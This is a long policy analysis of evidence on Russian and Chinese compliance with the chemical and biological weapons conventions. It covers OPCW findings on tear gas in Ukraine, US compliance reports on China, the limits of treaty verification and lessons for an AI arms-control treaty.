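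Police can lawfully fire riot-control gas at their own citizens, but soldiers cannot fire it at an enemy. The distinction makes sense because people in a riot can escape the gas by going home, while soldiers who leave a trench to escape it become targets for drones and artillery. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) attributes many more Ukrainian deaths to this indirect effect than to poisoning.

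Soldiers also cannot easily tell which gas they are breathing. In The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*, Colonel Artem Vlasiuk, a Ukrainian chemical-defence officer, said that his side had been able to identify the gas in only 15 of the 323 attacks it recorded in one month of 2024. The detectors it needed cost between $100,000 and $600,000 each. An army that mistakes tear gas for a deadly agent may retaliate with one, so a ban on all gas in war is safer than a ban that depends on telling gases apart.

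This rule restricts the use of a product that is legal to make. Russia is allowed to make tear-gas grenades for its police, and its army can break the rule as soon as a commander gives them to a drone unit. A treaty that let armies own targeting software but restricted its use would have the same weakness.

### What the OPCW found in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using toxic chemicals throughout the full-scale war. In May 2024 the OPCW called the information from both sides "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then started asking for technical visits, and the OPCW has published three reports on them.

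The first report concerned an attack on 20 September 2024 near Illinka, a village in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Five Ukrainian border guards heard a drone approach and then something land in their trench. One of them went to look and found a grenade. He noticed a pungent smell, and his eyes watered for about five minutes. Two days later, investigators from Ukraine's security service collected the grenade, soil from a dark splash next to it, and soil from about ten metres away as a control.

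The OPCW team relied on samples that Ukraine had collected, so it focused on whether anyone could have tampered with them. It checked the seals, compared the data embedded in photographs and videos with the written records, and interviewed four people without Ukrainian officials present. Two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in the soil next to it (OPCW, 2024). One of them also detected a trace in the control soil.

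The second report covered three attacks in October 2024. The laboratories found CS in all the grenades and in soil and vegetation from where they had landed (OPCW, 2025). For the third report, published in June 2025, they also found a trace of CS on the frame of a wrecked drone (OPCW, 2025), which fits Ukraine's account that drones deliver the grenades.

None of the reports identifies who dropped the grenades. Some commentators overlook this. *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says the OPCW confirmed Russia's use of riot-control agents, but the OPCW had confirmed only the agent, not who used it. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports the finding correctly.

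The other evidence does point to Russia. The Illinka grenade had the Cyrillic marking RG-Vo, and Ukraine traces that model to two Russian research institutes, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025). The Ukrainian government (2025) told the OPCW that its forces do not use this grenade or any riot-control agent. A Russian marking cannot prove who dropped a grenade, because armies capture each other's weapons. But Russian use is a far simpler explanation than Ukraine gassing its own trenches with captured grenades and then either deceiving the soldiers the OPCW interviewed or persuading them to lie.

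### The chloropicrin claims and Ukraine's count

Chloropicrin is a choking agent that can kill in an enclosed space. The CWC lists it in Schedule 3, so nobody could defend its use as riot control. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using it. According to FDD, an American government laboratory had analysed the filter from a Ukrainian soldier's gas mask.

In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said they could also confirm the use of chloropicrin, and that using it and tear gas had become "standard practice" for Russian troops. They said Russia's military leadership supported the attacks, and that Russia was investing heavily in its chemical weapons programme and recruiting scientists for it.

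This is a much more serious accusation than using tear gas, and the public evidence for it is weaker. The two services did not publish their intelligence. For the Illinka report, the OPCW asked its laboratories to look for every scheduled chemical, which would include chloropicrin, and they reported only CS and related compounds. These results do not disprove the claim, because the OPCW has tested samples from only a few attacks. Three intelligence services and the American government may well be right, but no international body has confirmed their claim.

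Ukraine says it had recorded more than 6,900 chemical attacks by February 2025, 9,905 by that July and 14,189 by the end of November 2026. The latest figure comes from UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026), which adds that 3,664 soldiers had sought medical help. Ukraine says at least three had died directly from the chemicals by mid-2025. If the counts are comparable, attacks were most frequent in the first half of 2025, when the Dutch and Germans were preparing their warning, and have since been less than half as frequent.

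The total is uncertain because Ukraine, a party to the war, produced the count, and Vlasiuk's figures imply that its troops often did not know what the gas was. But the OPCW found CS in samples from every incident in its first two reports, so the rest of Ukraine's reports are unlikely to be mostly invented.

### Ukraine's national report

In November 2026 Ukraine tried to supply the missing step by sending all CWC members the results of its own investigation into the Illinka attack, which named Russian military personnel as the attackers. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports that, according to investigators, a Russian state defence enterprise mass-produces the grenades, and a military arsenal receives them and supplies units at the front. A regular supply from factory to front would be hard to explain as the work of a few undisciplined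 soldiers.

Ukraine did this work with expert support from the OPCW's secretariat. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government said the secretariat had confirmed that the report's methods met its own standards. Britain did not claim that the secretariat had endorsed the report's conclusions, and it called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible" as the next step.

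The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reported that on 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using riot-control gas and asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. The OPCW statement it quoted confirmed only that the organisation's laboratories had found CS in the samples. Ukraine had been asking for an investigation since July 2025, when Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, promised closer monitoring and told Ukraine to take the proposal to the other members.

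### Russia's accusations against Ukraine

Tarabrin told the November meeting that the campaign against Russia was "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated", TASS reported. After the third OPCW report, his mission had said that the reports on Ukraine misled the world. It called the samples "alleged trophies" of the Ukrainians, according to TASS. By using that phrase, the mission cast doubt on where the grenades came from without disputing that they contained CS.

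Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. RIA Novosti, another state news agency, reported Russia's claim that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin munitions in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026. According to TASS's *Russia waits for OPCW to react to Kiev’s use of toxic chemicals*, Russia told the OPCW that it had found smoke grenades containing chloropicrin at Ukrainian positions, and that a drone had attacked a school building with the same substance. In TASS's *Ukraine’s chemical weapon provocations, terrorism*, Tarabrin said that Russian troops had found makeshift laboratories where Ukrainians produced toxic chemicals, and that Ukraine was planning incidents to blame on Russia.

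In July 2025 Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit under Article VIII, which Ukraine had also used. Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the visit a year later, and Tarabrin was still citing the request in November 2026. Russia says it has sent the OPCW photographs and videos, but unlike Ukraine it has no published laboratory result from the organisation.

A visit would be worthwhile whatever Russia's motives for requesting it. If Ukraine has used chloropicrin, it has also broken the convention, and Russia's own violations would not excuse that. But finding chloropicrin in a grenade would not show which army had used it, a problem Ukraine has faced since 2024. Ukrainian violations also would not explain Salisbury or Navalny's poisoning in 2020, which both happened before the full-scale war.

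International bodies have confirmed the substance in three of the five cases below but have blamed Russia in only one. That accusation came from UN experts, not the OPCW.

| Case | Substance confirmed by an international body | Attribution by an international body | Attribution by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018 | Yes: the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of a Novichok | None | Britain and its allies blame Russia, as does the Hughes inquiry |
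| Navalny, 2020 | Yes: the OPCW confirmed a nerve agent, possibly a new Novichok | Two UN special rapporteurs blamed Russia; the OPCW named nobody | Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden blame Russia |
| Navalny, 2024 | No: only national laboratories have reported epibatidine | None | The same five governments blame Russia |
| Tear gas in Ukraine | Yes: three OPCW reports found CS | None | Ukraine, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, among others, blame Russia |
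| Chloropicrin in Ukraine | No | None | The United States, the Netherlands and Germany blame Russia; Russia blames Ukraine |

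## What does the evidence show about China's compliance?

There is much less public evidence that China has broken either convention than that Russia has. No Chinese leader has admitted a violation, as Yeltsin did, and no insider has come forward with an account like Pasechnik's or papers like Katayev's. The OPCW has never confirmed a poisoning that governments then blamed on Beijing. Almost all of the case against China comes from the US government, which finds Russia "in violation" of the BWC but says only that China's activities raise concerns.

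### The biological programme China has never declared

The most serious allegation is that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, as the U.S. Department of State assesses in its April 2025 report. The programme reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularaemia. The department says "historical information suggests" that China produced them at two facilities, in Beijing and Lingbao. The 2024 edition named neither facility.

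China had reasons to want biological weapons. The Soviet Union, its neighbour and later its enemy, had a large programme, and Japan had used them in China between 1937 and 1945. *China Biological Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, gives an estimate that more than 250,000 Chinese citizens may have died in those attacks.

China did not join the BWC until 15 November 1984, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), so nothing it did before then could have broken the treaty. The State Department dates production at the two sites to before China signed the BWC "in 1972", which looks like a slip, since the same page gives 1984 as the year China joined. China would have broken the treaty if it continued the programme after November 1984, as the department's dates imply, or if it never destroyed what was left or turned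 it to peaceful use. The department says it doesn't have enough information to decide the second point.

China has submitted the BWC's declaration forms every year since 1989. Since 1991 the forms have asked about past offensive programmes, and China has never declared one. If the American assessment that it had one is right, China has misled the other members for more than 30 years. False declarations would break a political commitment rather than the treaty.

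### Marine toxins

The department's main current concern is military research on marine toxins, poisons that come from sea creatures and algae. Chinese institutions identify and test these toxins, and China does not report the work on its forms. The Washington Times (2025) reports that American intelligence agencies suspect China of using research on seafood poisoning as a cover for weapons development. The Washington Times (2024) cited a 2014 paper, paid for by a Chinese state science fund, that named three marine toxins as potential biological weapons.

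The 2014 paper is weak evidence. A government with a secret toxin weapon would hardly pay scientists to discuss it in an open journal, and anyone working on defences has to know which poisons an enemy might use. Shellfish poisoning is also an ordinary public health problem. But if the military work is defensive, China could describe it in the section of the forms for biodefence research, and leaving it out makes even harmless research look suspicious.

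The 2025 finding is also oddly worded. The department first writes that China "previously engaged" in activities with potential weapons applications, including toxin research, as if they were over, but later writes that Chinese military medical institutions did such research in 2024. "Previously" may only refer to the year the report covers. Either way, this is a compliance concern, not a finding of violation.

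### How the American wording changed

Washington used to go further. The table shows how the department described China's compliance with the BWC in its main editions since 2005. The older wording comes from NTI, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) and from The Washington Times (2021). ("BW" stands for biological weapons.)

| Edition | What the department said about China | Source |
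|---|---|---|
| 2005 | China maintains "some elements of an offensive BW capability in violation of its BWC obligations" | NTI |
| 2010 | No claim of an offensive programme, but much uncertainty because China had disclosed nothing about its past | NTI |
| 2014 | The information "did not establish that China is engaged in activities prohibited by the BWC" | NTI |
| 2018 | No entry on China | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |
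| 2019 | Activities with "potential dual-use applications", which raises concerns | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |
| 2021 | The same kind of concern, without the word "potential" | The Washington Times |
| 2024 | "Possible development of toxins for military purposes", which raises concerns | U.S. Department of State |
| 2025 | "Research of toxins for potential military purposes", which raises concerns | U.S. Department of State |

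China disclosed nothing that explains why the charge of violation disappeared between 2005 and 2010. The department probably became less sure of its evidence or began to require more of it. Politics may also have mattered, because the charge dates from George W. Bush's presidency, lapsed under Barack Obama and returned in a milder form under Donald Trump. But Joe Biden's officials kept the concern and sharpened it in 2024, so party politics can't fully explain the changes.

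Some of the changes mean less than they seem to. The Washington Times took the omission of the word "potential" in 2021 as a sign of new intelligence. But The Washington Times (2022) reported that the department was still writing about "dual-use applications" a year later, and dual-use research, by definition, could have a civilian purpose.

The change from "possible development" in the 2024 edition to "research" in the 2025 edition could matter more. Article I of the BWC forbids members to develop toxins for hostile purposes but doesn't mention research, so the earlier wording suggests a breach, while the later wording might describe lawful work. The department didn't say whether it meant to soften the finding. The 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, was published under Trump but covers Biden's last full year in office.

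### Chemical weapons and knockout drugs

China's chemical record is more open. After joining the CWC in 1997, China declared a former chemical weapons programme, which it said it had ended. The Arms Control Association counts more than 500 OPCW inspections in China by 2024. These inspections are good evidence about the sites China declared but much weaker evidence about anything it left out, since a military laboratory working on small amounts of a drug might never appear on the inspectors' list.

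The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) says that the United States has been unable to certify China's compliance since 2021 because of Chinese research on toxins and "pharmaceutical-based agents". These agents are drugs like fentanyl, a very strong painkiller, that soldiers or police could spray to knock people out. Scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in the drugs' military uses. The next year's report, quoted in The Washington Times, added that the military had "expressed interest in funding the development and production" of them.

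These drugs are dangerous because nobody can control the dose in a crowded room. In 2002 Russian special forces pumped a fentanyl-type gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of people, and the gas killed more than 100 of the hostages.

Until 2021, states disputed whether the CWC let police spray drugs that act on the brain, because the treaty allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement. That year the annual conference of CWC members decided that spraying these drugs is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. China, Russia, Iran and Syria voted against the decision, arguing that each state may choose its own police methods. In November 2023 Chinese officials told the Americans that China does not use fentanyl for law enforcement.

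China's position is awkward because it defends a right that it says it doesn't exercise. But it argued the point in public, which is very different from hiding a weapon. Interest among military scientists does not show that anyone has made a weapon, and the department doesn't accuse China of having used one. The United States has not tested its suspicions with a challenge inspection and prefers to try diplomacy first.

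### China's denials and complaints

China denies ever having had a biological weapons program. In 2002 it declared that it had "never developed, produced or stockpiled any biological weapons". After the 2005 American finding, Zhang Yan, a foreign ministry arms control official, called the charges "far from the truth", as quoted by DefenceTalk. In 2024 a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the latest finding as false and accused the United States of inventing threats as a pretext for containing other countries.

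China has been less willing to discuss the details. American officials raised the BWC with their Chinese counterparts in 2017 and 2018. Chinese officials then missed a planned session, citing technical problems, and refused to meet the next year. The two governments did discuss compliance in Washington in November 2023. China gave up an easy chance to answer questions by avoiding a meeting, but that isn't evidence of a weapons programme.

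China's support for inspection has been uneven. In a 2000 defence white paper, it said that the Biological Weapons Convention needed a verification mechanism. But when negotiators produced a draft in 2001, China joined Iran, Cuba and Pakistan in objecting that it would promote discriminatory export controls. The United States also rejected the draft. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had written that Chinese companies had reportedly sold Iran equipment that could be used in a biological weapons programme. China tightened its export rules in 2002 with a control list that matches the one Western exporters use, although NTI found that the agencies enforcing it had too few staff and too little money.

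China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has good reason to call the country "a victim of chemical weapons" in its *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Japanese troops left large numbers of chemical shells in China in 1945, and the convention obliges Japan to destroy them. Japan was due to finish in 2007 but is still working on it. In May 2026, shells ruptured during disposal in northeastern China and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers, according to a news report reprinted by IDSA (2026).

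Beijing also joined Moscow in complaining about American laboratories abroad, and in the 2023 talks the United States asked China to stop spreading false claims about them. China's general position is that arms control should treat states more equally. China (2026) told the OPCW in March that its new white paper proposes "fair, cooperative, balanced and effective" arms control.

### How much weight the American reports can bear

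A reader outside government can't check most of the American case against China. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected that the 2020 edition made accusations without evidence and put the details in a classified annex. FAS also thought the Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties. Its criticism mainly concerned the findings on nuclear agreements, including the claim that China might have tested nuclear weapons. Washington has since made that claim more specific but has not convinced the test-ban monitors, Hansler and Atwood (2026) reported in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*. FAS's criticism applies at least as well to the biological findings, which include even less information about their sources.

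Accusations based on secret evidence can be right, as the American one about Sverdlovsk was, or badly wrong, as the one about Iraq was. In June 2003 the State Department judged that Iraq had biological weapons and had rebuilt its production under civilian cover, partly in mobile facilities. UN inspectors had collected more than 100 biological samples in the months before the American-led invasion, and all of them fitted what Iraq had declared. The American-led team that later searched the country found no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new biological weapons programme after 1996. Iraq had apparently destroyed its hidden stocks in 1991 and 1992.

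Some of the reasoning about Iraq resembles the reasoning about China. In both cases American officials knew that a country had equipment with civilian and military uses, believed it had once had a weapons programme, and saw that it was hiding things. Saddam Hussein was secretive partly because he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. The judgement about China could still be right. In the early 1990s American officials correctly judged that Iraq had made biological weapons, while Iraq admitted only to basic research. Iraq disclosed much more about producing them after a senior official defected in 1995. But the American judgement about Iraq was wrong in 2003, so capacity and secrecy alone are poor guides to what a country is making.

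The department's findings also sometimes differ from the intelligence agencies' views. In 2005 the agencies agreed that it was unclear whether Cuba had ever had an offensive biological weapons effort, but policy officials looked at the same reporting and stood by their earlier judgement that Cuba had at least a limited one.

The press then tends to drop the remaining caution. In 2025 the department wrote that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons. The Washington Times reported this as the department's first statement that China was using AI for suspected bioweapons research. It also said that China "appears to be violating" the CWC, a much stronger claim than a failure to certify compliance.

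The best public argument for a current programme comes from Chinese military writing. The same article mentions an army textbook that discusses "specific ethnic genetic attacks" as a possible form of future war. It also mentions a report by a group called the BioThreats Initiative, which concluded from open sources that the Chinese army is secretly working on biological weapons. The textbook shows that Chinese officers think about biological warfare, which is worrying. But officers everywhere study weapons their own side doesn't have, and a passage in a textbook doesn't identify a laboratory, a weapon or an order to build one.

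Covid-19 is not evidence that China has violated the BWC. The 2025 compliance report doesn't mention the virus, and in 2021 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that it was not developed as a biological weapon. If it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, that would be a terrible failure of safety and candour, but an accident in civilian research does not break the BWC.

China therefore probably had a biological weapons programme that it has never declared, although the public has to rely on Washington's word for most of that. It also does military research on toxins and drugs, which it explains poorly. Nobody has publicly shown that it has a biological or chemical weapons programme today. The claim that "Russia and China cheated" on these treaties is right about Russia but unproven for China.

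China's own disclosures suggest that a treaty's terms may matter. China admitted to a past chemical weapons programme under the CWC, which requires declarations and sends inspectors to check them, but it has admitted to no biological weapons programme under the BWC, where nobody checks the declarations. It may have had no biological programme to declare. But if it did have one, as the United States says, China was more honest when it expected inspectors.

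## Why did the two conventions not stop cheating, and what did they achieve?

Neither convention stopped Russia from cheating, but only the CWC has inspectors to check compliance. They watched eight countries destroy every chemical weapon they had declared. The BWC has no inspectors, so its members judge their own conduct, and 35 years of attempts to change that have failed.

### The same laboratory, legal or illegal

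The BWC's ban depends on purpose, so an inspector who finds a vessel of anthrax bacteria has to work out why it is there. The quantity shows the purpose only in extreme cases, such as tonnes of dried spores, which no vaccine requires. Bacteria also multiply quickly, so a state with a small seed culture and a large fermenter does not need to keep a stockpile and can grow one when it wants to.

The United States has tested the limits of this rule itself. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had set up a small germ factory from commercial parts to learn whether terrorists could do the same. Neither project used dangerous germs, and officials considered both defensive. But the treaty also bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, and some American experts thought the bomblet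 violated that ban. If American satellites had found a similar factory in Siberia, the State Department would very probably have cited it as evidence that Russia was violating the treaty.

Governments that have to guess at purpose from a distance can get it badly wrong. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, cites the pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples had seemed to show that it made weapons. (Lewis calls them biological weapons, but the American accusation concerned an ingredient of VX, a nerve agent.)

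Visiting only the most secure laboratories could miss a weapon made in a less secure one, or in several small ones with AI design tools and desktop DNA synthesisers, as Zakaria and Naik (2025) point out in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*. They think nobody can check all biological research, and propose that a BWC body look for warning signs, such as strange outbreaks or unusual purchases, and grade each state on a scale that ends in deliberate violation. A scale would be fairer to poor countries that lack the staff to comply, but it would do much less about Russia, which has the staff and keeps its military laboratories closed.

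### The inspection protocol of 2001

In 1972 the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, and the Nixon administration, which had already given up its own biological weapons, was willing to sign the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections. After the Cold War, the members tried to add a way to check compliance. A committee of experts began studying the options in 1991, and negotiators then spent years on a legally binding protocol. Their draft would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, sent inspectors on random visits to some of them, and created an organisation to investigate suspected breaches.

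In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft and that editing could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies at risk.

Washington had a good case on the first point. Russia had allowed visits to civilian institutes in the 1990s but never opened its military ones. For four years, Iraq had hidden its biological weapons production from UN inspectors who had much stronger powers than the protocol would have granted. Random visits would probably not have exposed Biopreparat either.

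However, the protocol would have made a false declaration a breach of international law. At present, a member that leaves a laboratory off its yearly form breaks only a political commitment, and an accuser has to prove what the laboratory is for, which is much harder than proving that it exists. The second objection partly reflected national interest, because the United States had the largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme, and so had the most to expose.

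The draft might have failed even without the American refusal, since China and several other states disliked it for different reasons. But the negotiators worked by consensus, so the refusal was enough to end the talks. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, writes that several delegations wanted to continue and could have done so under a different rule.

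Since 2001 the BWC has had no inspectors to look for Russian violations, partly because Washington preferred no inspections to weak ones. People who cite Russian cheating as a reason to avoid treaties usually leave out Washington's role.

### The working group since 2022

In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification among its seven subjects. The group, too, decides by consensus. In late 2024 Russia blocked a widely supported plan for a special conference to create two bodies, one for scientific advice and one for technical aid, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

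By the end of the group's December 2025 session, delegates had agreed on only about half of its final report. The annual meeting of all members opened three days later and closed the same day. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench by an author who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, blames Russia for the deadlock. Russian objections about how observers could take part had already reduced the two previous annual meetings to formalities.

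In February 2026 the Russian delegation suggested that the negotiation was only a "first reading" of the text. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that the chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, firmly rejected this.

The August session went better. By its end, delegates had settled 93.5% of the report at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia and Iran had been the main objectors at recent sessions, but the United States also raised several objections in August, including one to the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Export controls remain one of the hardest subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some members want easier access to biological equipment and materials, while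 others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

On verification, the draft would set up another working group, open to all members, to discuss possible methods and whether any should be binding. Even complete agreement on the draft would not create inspections. A diplomat presenting the compromise text said it didn't "prescribe too much what experts should talk about", according to a United Nations transcript.

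The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### The American plan to use AI

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal surprised people who follow the convention because Washington had been wary of verification since 2001. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft reported that Kremlin spokesman Dmitri Peskov praised the idea at once. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that the United States also urged other countries at the General Assembly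 to join the effort.

The White House published no plan with the speech. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI might help fill in the yearly forms, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and, according to The Trench, did not connect it with AI.

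In his written testimony to the Senate in March, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) promised to make the system a reality "in the very near term" but did not explain how it would work. Five months later, the American delegation in Geneva was questioning whether verification should be binding.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to worry less about the details and use the political opening. The advice was sensible because American opposition had long blocked the subject. But software can only analyse information that somebody has collected. Many members send no yearly form, and Washington regards Russia's and China's forms as incomplete. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*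 adds that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to.

A good model might still detect odd patterns in scientific papers or purchasing records, which would help analysts decide where to look. It could not tell a vaccine project from a weapons project if the data on both looked the same. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) concludes that AI cannot replace human judgement about whether a state is complying. Members would also have to trust whoever built the system, and Russia would be very unlikely to accept American software's finding that it had violated the convention.

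### How the CWC checks its members

A state that joins the CWC first declares how many chemical weapons it has, where it keeps them, and which factories made them. Inspectors visit each site, check the declaration against what they find, and secure the stores so that nobody can secretly remove anything. The state then builds or hires plants to destroy the weapons, and inspectors watch the destruction and measure what goes into the plants.

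The treaty required its original members to destroy 1% of their chemical weapons in the most dangerous category within three years of April 1997, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten.

Inspectors also visit civilian chemical sites, because companies that make pesticides and plastics could make weapons. The OPCW's annual report (2025) records 200 such inspections in 2024. Eleven were at sites that handle Schedule 1 chemicals and 52 at sites that handle Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals. The remaining 137 were at plants that make other chemicals but might be able to switch to scheduled ones.

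No member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

The promise of access "any time, anywhere" has limits. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request it considers abusive if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The suspected state must admit the inspectors, but it can negotiate over what they see and cover equipment or papers that it says are unrelated. It may also keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which is long enough to remove a few grams of nerve agent and scrub a room.

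A challenge inspection could easily find nothing even when the accusation is true, and the accused government would then claim to have been cleared. The accuser might have to reveal how it knew where to look, and could expect a request to inspect one of its own secret sites in return. Governments have also found easier ways to act, such as raising doubts privately, as the United States has done with China, or inviting the OPCW onto their own territory, as Britain and Ukraine did. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

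### What the inspectors achieved

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapons stockpile in the world. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals. Eight countries had declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that asked the OPCW not to name it. Russia had the largest, nearly 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in September 2017.

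Fourteen countries, including China, declared a total of 97 factories that had made chemical weapons. They have destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. Inspectors also oversee the destruction of the shells that Japan left in China. By the end of 2024, Japan had destroyed nearly 119,000 of some 154,000.

Russia and the United States missed the 2007 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and then the extended deadline in 2012. Russia was short of money, and American and European governments paid for part of its work. The United States faced local opposition to incinerators and finished almost six years after Russia. But neither delay looked like secret cheating, because the inspectors knew how much of each stockpile was left.

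Disarmament was easier because the United States and Russia wanted to get rid of their chemical weapons. The shells were old, some leaked, and two countries with thousands of nuclear warheads had little use for them. The CWC still mattered because it let each side verify that the other was disarming.

The BWC's achievement is harder to measure. Guthrie credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. Lewis's explanation is that the weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they may infect the attacker. Both are probably right. The treaty did not restrain the Soviet Union, but it made Biopreparat illegal, which gave the American and British ambassadors grounds to protest in 1990.

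### What slipped through

The OPCW's inspectors checked the stockpile that Russia declared, which did not include the Novichok agents. In July 2026 Britain was still imposing sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories accused of helping to develop chemical weapons, including Novichok, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

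An assassination also takes very little poison. The CWC allows each member up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection, while the poison that killed Dawn Sturgess fitted in a perfume bottle. Inspectors who visit factories and count shells have little chance of finding a bottle. If the weapon is tear gas, they may find it in a police store, where it is legal.

Syria cheated while inspectors were in the country. It joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By 2016 the OPCW seemed to have overseen the end of the programme. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* recounts how OPCW investigators later proved that Syria had not complied and had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In several attacks Syrian forces used chlorine, which waterworks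 everywhere keep in stock.

Investigators caught Syria cheating, but that did not make it comply. Treaty members tried for a decade to make Bashar al-Assad's government tell the whole truth about its chemical weapons. A new government promised full cooperation only after he fled in December 2024. Still, the declared chemicals were gone, and his army could no longer use them in the civil war.

### Which of these AI resembles

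Inspectors succeeded with large physical stocks that governments had declared, and failed with whatever was hidden, small or in ordinary civilian use. Most military AI would be hard to inspect for the same reasons. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage may differ very little from one that monitors traffic, and an army can run it in a headquarters that no foreigner visits. Disarmament would also be harder to verify for AI than for chemical weapons, because a burned shell is gone but a deleted program may survive as a copy.

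The large computing clusters that train advanced models are a partial exception, because they are hard to hide. A government could declare them as it declares chemical plants, and private chemical companies already operate under regular inspections. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, which is harder than identifying a chemical.

Motives differ even more. Moscow and Washington were glad to get rid of their nerve gas, while armies are buying AI because they expect it to win battles. Lewis argues that arms agreements need a shared sense of danger, like the one the Cuban missile crisis created about nuclear weapons. He thinks Russia and China are unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously. Cheating on an AI treaty would also bring a larger reward than hiding a nerve agent.

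But a military advantage is hard to keep secret once an army uses it. A poisoner can kill one person with a small amount of poison and hope that doctors blame something else. An army that relied on banned autonomous weapons would have to use them in large numbers, and its enemy would collect the wreckage.

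## How have Russia and China behaved under other arms treaties?

The biological and chemical conventions ban weapons that most armies can do without. Nuclear treaties are a harder test of compliance because they limit the weapons Moscow values most. Moscow has cheated on some of these treaties too. But for years it kept to limits that American inspectors could check, and it more or less kept to one set of those limits after inspections ended. China has accepted so few limits on its forces that there is little record to judge.

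### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither country could hope to strike first and survive retaliation. Large radars could guide such defences and took years to build, so the treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outwards.

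In 1983 American satellites spotted a new Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, facing across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet Union then dismantled it.

Ten months later he was still denying that the biological weapons programme existed. Satellites could photograph the radar but not what Biopreparat was making inside its laboratories.

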